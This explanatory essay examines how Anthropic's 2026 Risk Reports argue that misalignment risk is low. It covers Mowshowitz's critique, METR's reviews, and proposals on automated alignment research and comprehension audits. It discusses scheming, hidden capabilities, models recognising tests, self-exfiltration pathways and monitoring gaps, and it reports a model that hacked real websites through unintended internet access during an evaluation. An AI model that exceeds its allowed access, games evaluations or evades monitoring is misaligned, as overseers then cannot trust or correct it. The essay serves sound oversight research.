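Anthropic has used several ways of dividing the question of whether its Claude models are safe enough. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) considered possible pathways to catastrophe one at a time. For each, it stated how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, the model's goals and tendencies, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and factors specific to that pathway.

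Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) organised its section on sabotage by kind of evidence. One claim covered what to expect given earlier models and the incentives in training. Another covered the results of an *alignment assessment*, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a third structure, closer to an equation. The 186-page report deals separately with misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through its misalignment argument claim by claim (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

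Anthropic calls a computation inside a model *misaligned* if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for example because it was unethical or illegal. The risk is then the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after safeguards have prevented what they can. Anthropic divides this risk into three kinds:

- *Known misalignment* is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists.
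- *Unknown pervasive misalignment* would appear across a broad range of inputs, so tests ought to reveal it.
- *Unknown context-dependent misalignment* would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. The split is exact because misalignment must be either known or unknown, and either pervasive or context-dependent. But he doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

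### The August argument, claim by claim

Anthropic supports its estimate of the risk from misalignment with eight claims. It judged the claims itself, but the table suggests who else could check each one and what they would need.

| Claim | Who could check it | Evidence they would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Researchers who test whether a model can hide things | Tests of reasoning without written steps, of leaving a plan out of written reasoning, and of disguising actions |
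| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Incident investigators | Records of known misbehaviour and what it led to |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Alignment researchers from outside the company | Results from earlier models, details of training, and alignment tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | People skilled at provoking bad behaviour | Searches for rare conditions that trigger it |
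| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Security engineers | Trials that plant bad behaviour and count how often monitoring catches it |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Security engineers | The same trials, on the assumption that the alignment tests have failed |
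| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Security specialists who haven't seen the list | Their own lists, and incidents at other companies |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Staff who control access to training | Access records and checks of the training data |

Most of these claims are still too broad to be leaf questions. For example, Anthropic divides Claim 5 into four smaller claims, one of which concerns irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control. One leaf question under that claim could be whether the security system blocks a large file of model data from being sent to an outside server. An engineer could answer it by trying to send one.

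According to Mowshowitz, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a large review of past records, which it began after trouble at OpenAI. Mowshowitz therefore asks whether Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model. Monitoring may be better in everyday internal use than in evaluations, but someone checking Claim 5 should look for this sort of evidence.

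Claim 7 states that the list of dangers is long enough, which writers of assurance cases would call a side claim. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including a model that does deliberately poor safety research, one that hides weaknesses in code to help future models, and one that influences decisions in a major government. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but doesn't accept that ruling out these eight pathways excludes every other danger. He argues that a developer that has prepared for eight named threats has learned little about how it would cope with one that isn't on the list.

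He also objects that the definition of misalignment excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. He thinks much of the harm in recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do. An equation that adds up harm from misaligned computations can be exact and still omit such accidents. The coverage gap is then between the equation and the original question of whether using the model is safe.

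### When one wrong answer changes several others

Multiplying the three factors gives the right answer only if people estimate each one correctly given the factors before it. As an example with invented figures, if the chance that unknown pervasive misalignment exists is 1% and safeguards would fail to prevent 40% of the harm, these two factors multiply to 0.4%.

Suppose the model is better at hiding its intentions than anyone believed, so Claim 1 is false. Both the alignment tests and monitoring could then miss misalignment more easily. If the correct figures are 5% and 90%, the product is 4.5%, about 11 times the first estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

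Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 for a similar reason. He doubts that the company would have mitigated pervasive misalignment that its methods had failed to find. Safeguards that don't depend on detection, such as strict limits on what a model can access, might still work.

Anthropic's eight claims supported a "very low" risk rating, but the company raised its final rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and points out that Anthropic already rates one part of the risk as "low" in Claim 8, so the total could hardly be lower.

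### METR checks one claim

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed parts of both 2026 reports. In February, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. That claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", much as the Nimrod's reviewers had treated open hazards as closed, though on a smaller scale. The report reached the right conclusion, but its argument was inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, and agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do such work in key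 areas.

METR's access to the August report differed from section to section. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but didn't, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Reviewers with only this access can judge whether the eight claims fit together, but they mostly have to trust the company's description of the evidence.

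The section on automated research received much closer attention. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had less than doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and spoke to researchers who could explain the numbers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

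METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The private version of the report was less definite about the speed-up. Brinsa explains that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

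The public wording described the central estimate accurately, but it didn't show how close that estimate was to 2 or how uncertain it was. This can happen whenever a sub-question is about whether an uncertain number is above or below a limit. If the hospital's technician measured a robot's stopping distance as 1.97 metres against a limit of 2 metres, with a tape measure that could be off by half a metre, "not established" would be a better answer than "pass".

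METR's estimate is also uncertain. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which gives a factor between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, according to Lorica.

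The two estimates also use slightly different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes Anthropic's August figure as a comparison with how fast its research would go without AI. METR compared progress with an earlier period and tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. That is below 2, although AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. A committee that splits a question about speed therefore has to specify a baseline.

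Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could still publish its conclusions freely and point out which redactions mattered.

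People still have to decide whether the evidence meets the threshold. In its review, METR called crossing the threshold plausible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

METR's 11 weeks of work gave readers a fuller answer than the public report had, but it covered one topic. If each of the eight claims about misalignment took as long, a single team working through them one at a time would need 88 weeks, but Anthropic published its two reports six months apart.

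### Questions on which experts err

AI systems may soon do much of the research that such reports rely on. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. The team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute and includes Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate method.

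Their first concern is that some sub-questions remain matters of judgement however finely people divide the original question. Researchers often study a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. A leaf question might be how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to whether a new, more capable model is *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. No measurement settles this, experts may disagree, and their judgement may be wrong in a consistent direction.

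Bowkis and colleagues compare this with the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Experiments and a new theory eventually corrected that mistake. But a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error, and the consequences may be too serious to allow a second attempt.

They also expect AI-written research to contain errors that people find especially hard to spot. Training that rewards human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

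Debate and iterated amplification assume that a person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful if each sub-question is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but how often sub-questions are easier in alignment research is, they say, an open question. Even when they are, occasional errors across many sub-questions can add up to a wrong verdict.

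### Two good results with one flaw

Their second concern is that correct findings can add up to an overconfident verdict. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent papers would, because they can all mislead if the theory is wrong.

For example, suppose researchers test a model for honesty and separately test whether it sabotages code. Before the tests, they think there is a 20% chance that it is scheming. A model that isn't scheming would always pass both tests, and a scheming one would have a 10% chance of passing each.

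If 200 of 1,000 such models are scheming and the tests fail independently, 20 of the 200 pass the first test, and 2 of those 20 also pass the second. The other 800 models all pass both, so a model that passes both has a 2 in 802 chance of scheming, or about 0.25%.

Now suppose both tests share a flaw, so that a scheming model passes both if it realises it is being tested. Twenty of the 200 scheming models realise this and pass both, while the other 180 fail both. The chance that a model with two passes is scheming is then 20 in 820, or about 2.4%, nearly ten times higher. Each test is as reliable as before and neither result is false, but the second test adds nothing, and eight more tests with the same flaw would add nothing either.

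The August report contains a step of this kind. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four subclaims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic rates unknown pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in each subclaim, but as "very unlikely" in Claim 3. Four independent reasons could justify the stronger wording, but experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models worked. If models of every generation can recognise the tests, the subclaims based on earlier models and on the alignment assessment are both weaker than they look.

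Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks the company underestimates how much this could undermine the assessment, especially for a dangerously misaligned model. He and Claude, which reviewed the report for Anthropic, also worry that if a company knows in advance how it will measure alignment, it may end up training models to do well on those measurements.

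Shared flaws matter less in Rushby's ten-part argument, where every subclaim had to be true and the limit on total doubt held however the subclaims were related. In the example with two tests, each result is meant to make up for the other's weakness, which works only if the weaknesses differ. The recombination rule therefore has to treat subclaims that are all necessary differently from evidence meant as backup.

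Bowkis and colleagues mention several possible remedies. Engineers could draw a network showing which uncertainties depend on which others, as Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed, but they can't draw a dependence that nobody has noticed. An AI system could select a few key papers so that people have fewer connections to consider, but they would have to trust its selection. It could also run a few new studies to capture what a large body of research has found. Researchers could score these studies by whether another AI system could predict the original conclusions from them.

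Their argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often safety assessments go wrong in this way. They suggest testing oversight methods on questions that only experts can answer. They also suggest having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, also with AI help, looks for them. That would provide the answer key that most studies of assurance cases have lacked.

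### Testing whether people understand the work

A person can answer a question about an experiment only if somebody still understands it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that a person supervises, corrects and approves the work but need not understand it. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

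In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed *comprehension audits* as a remedy. Independent auditors inside a company would follow its research and pick out important work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They would study the work and then question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Those people would not be allowed to use AI during the meeting.

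The auditors would expect different levels of understanding for different subjects:

- Staff would need a deep understanding of the design, of how the code behaves and of the process they followed.
- They would need to be familiar with the main findings and the analysis behind them.
- They would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field in general understands.

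Suppose a team has used AI agents to change a training method so that a model lies less. An auditor might ask why the team chose its training examples, how the training program handles a damaged file, and whether the model could have learned to recognise the honesty test. The auditor would not expect the team to explain which of the model's internal numbers make it honest.

If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that piece of work, and the company couldn't release anything that depended on it until the team had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release models, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety scheme for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on people showing such understanding.

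To show why audits are needed, Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had risen while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Automated accounts received far fewer comments still. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though they can read code carefully without commenting. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's work more carefully. They therefore expect the prospect of an audit to improve understanding even in teams that auditors don't visit.

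Auditing a sample takes less work than auditing everything. If staff don't understand one in ten pieces of work, 20 audits chosen at random have an 88% chance of including at least one of those pieces. A sample this size can reveal a widespread problem but leaves most individual cases unfound. Auditors who choose the most important work instead will protect against worse errors but learn less about the rest.

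The audits would test a team's collective understanding, so one member could explain the data and another the code. Bodkin and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect one person to know everything, but a team could pass even if nobody had thought about how the data and the code affect each other. A team that understands its work well can also share a false assumption with its auditors. The audits require the least understanding of what causes a model's behaviour, which is what somebody checking Claim 3 would most need to know.
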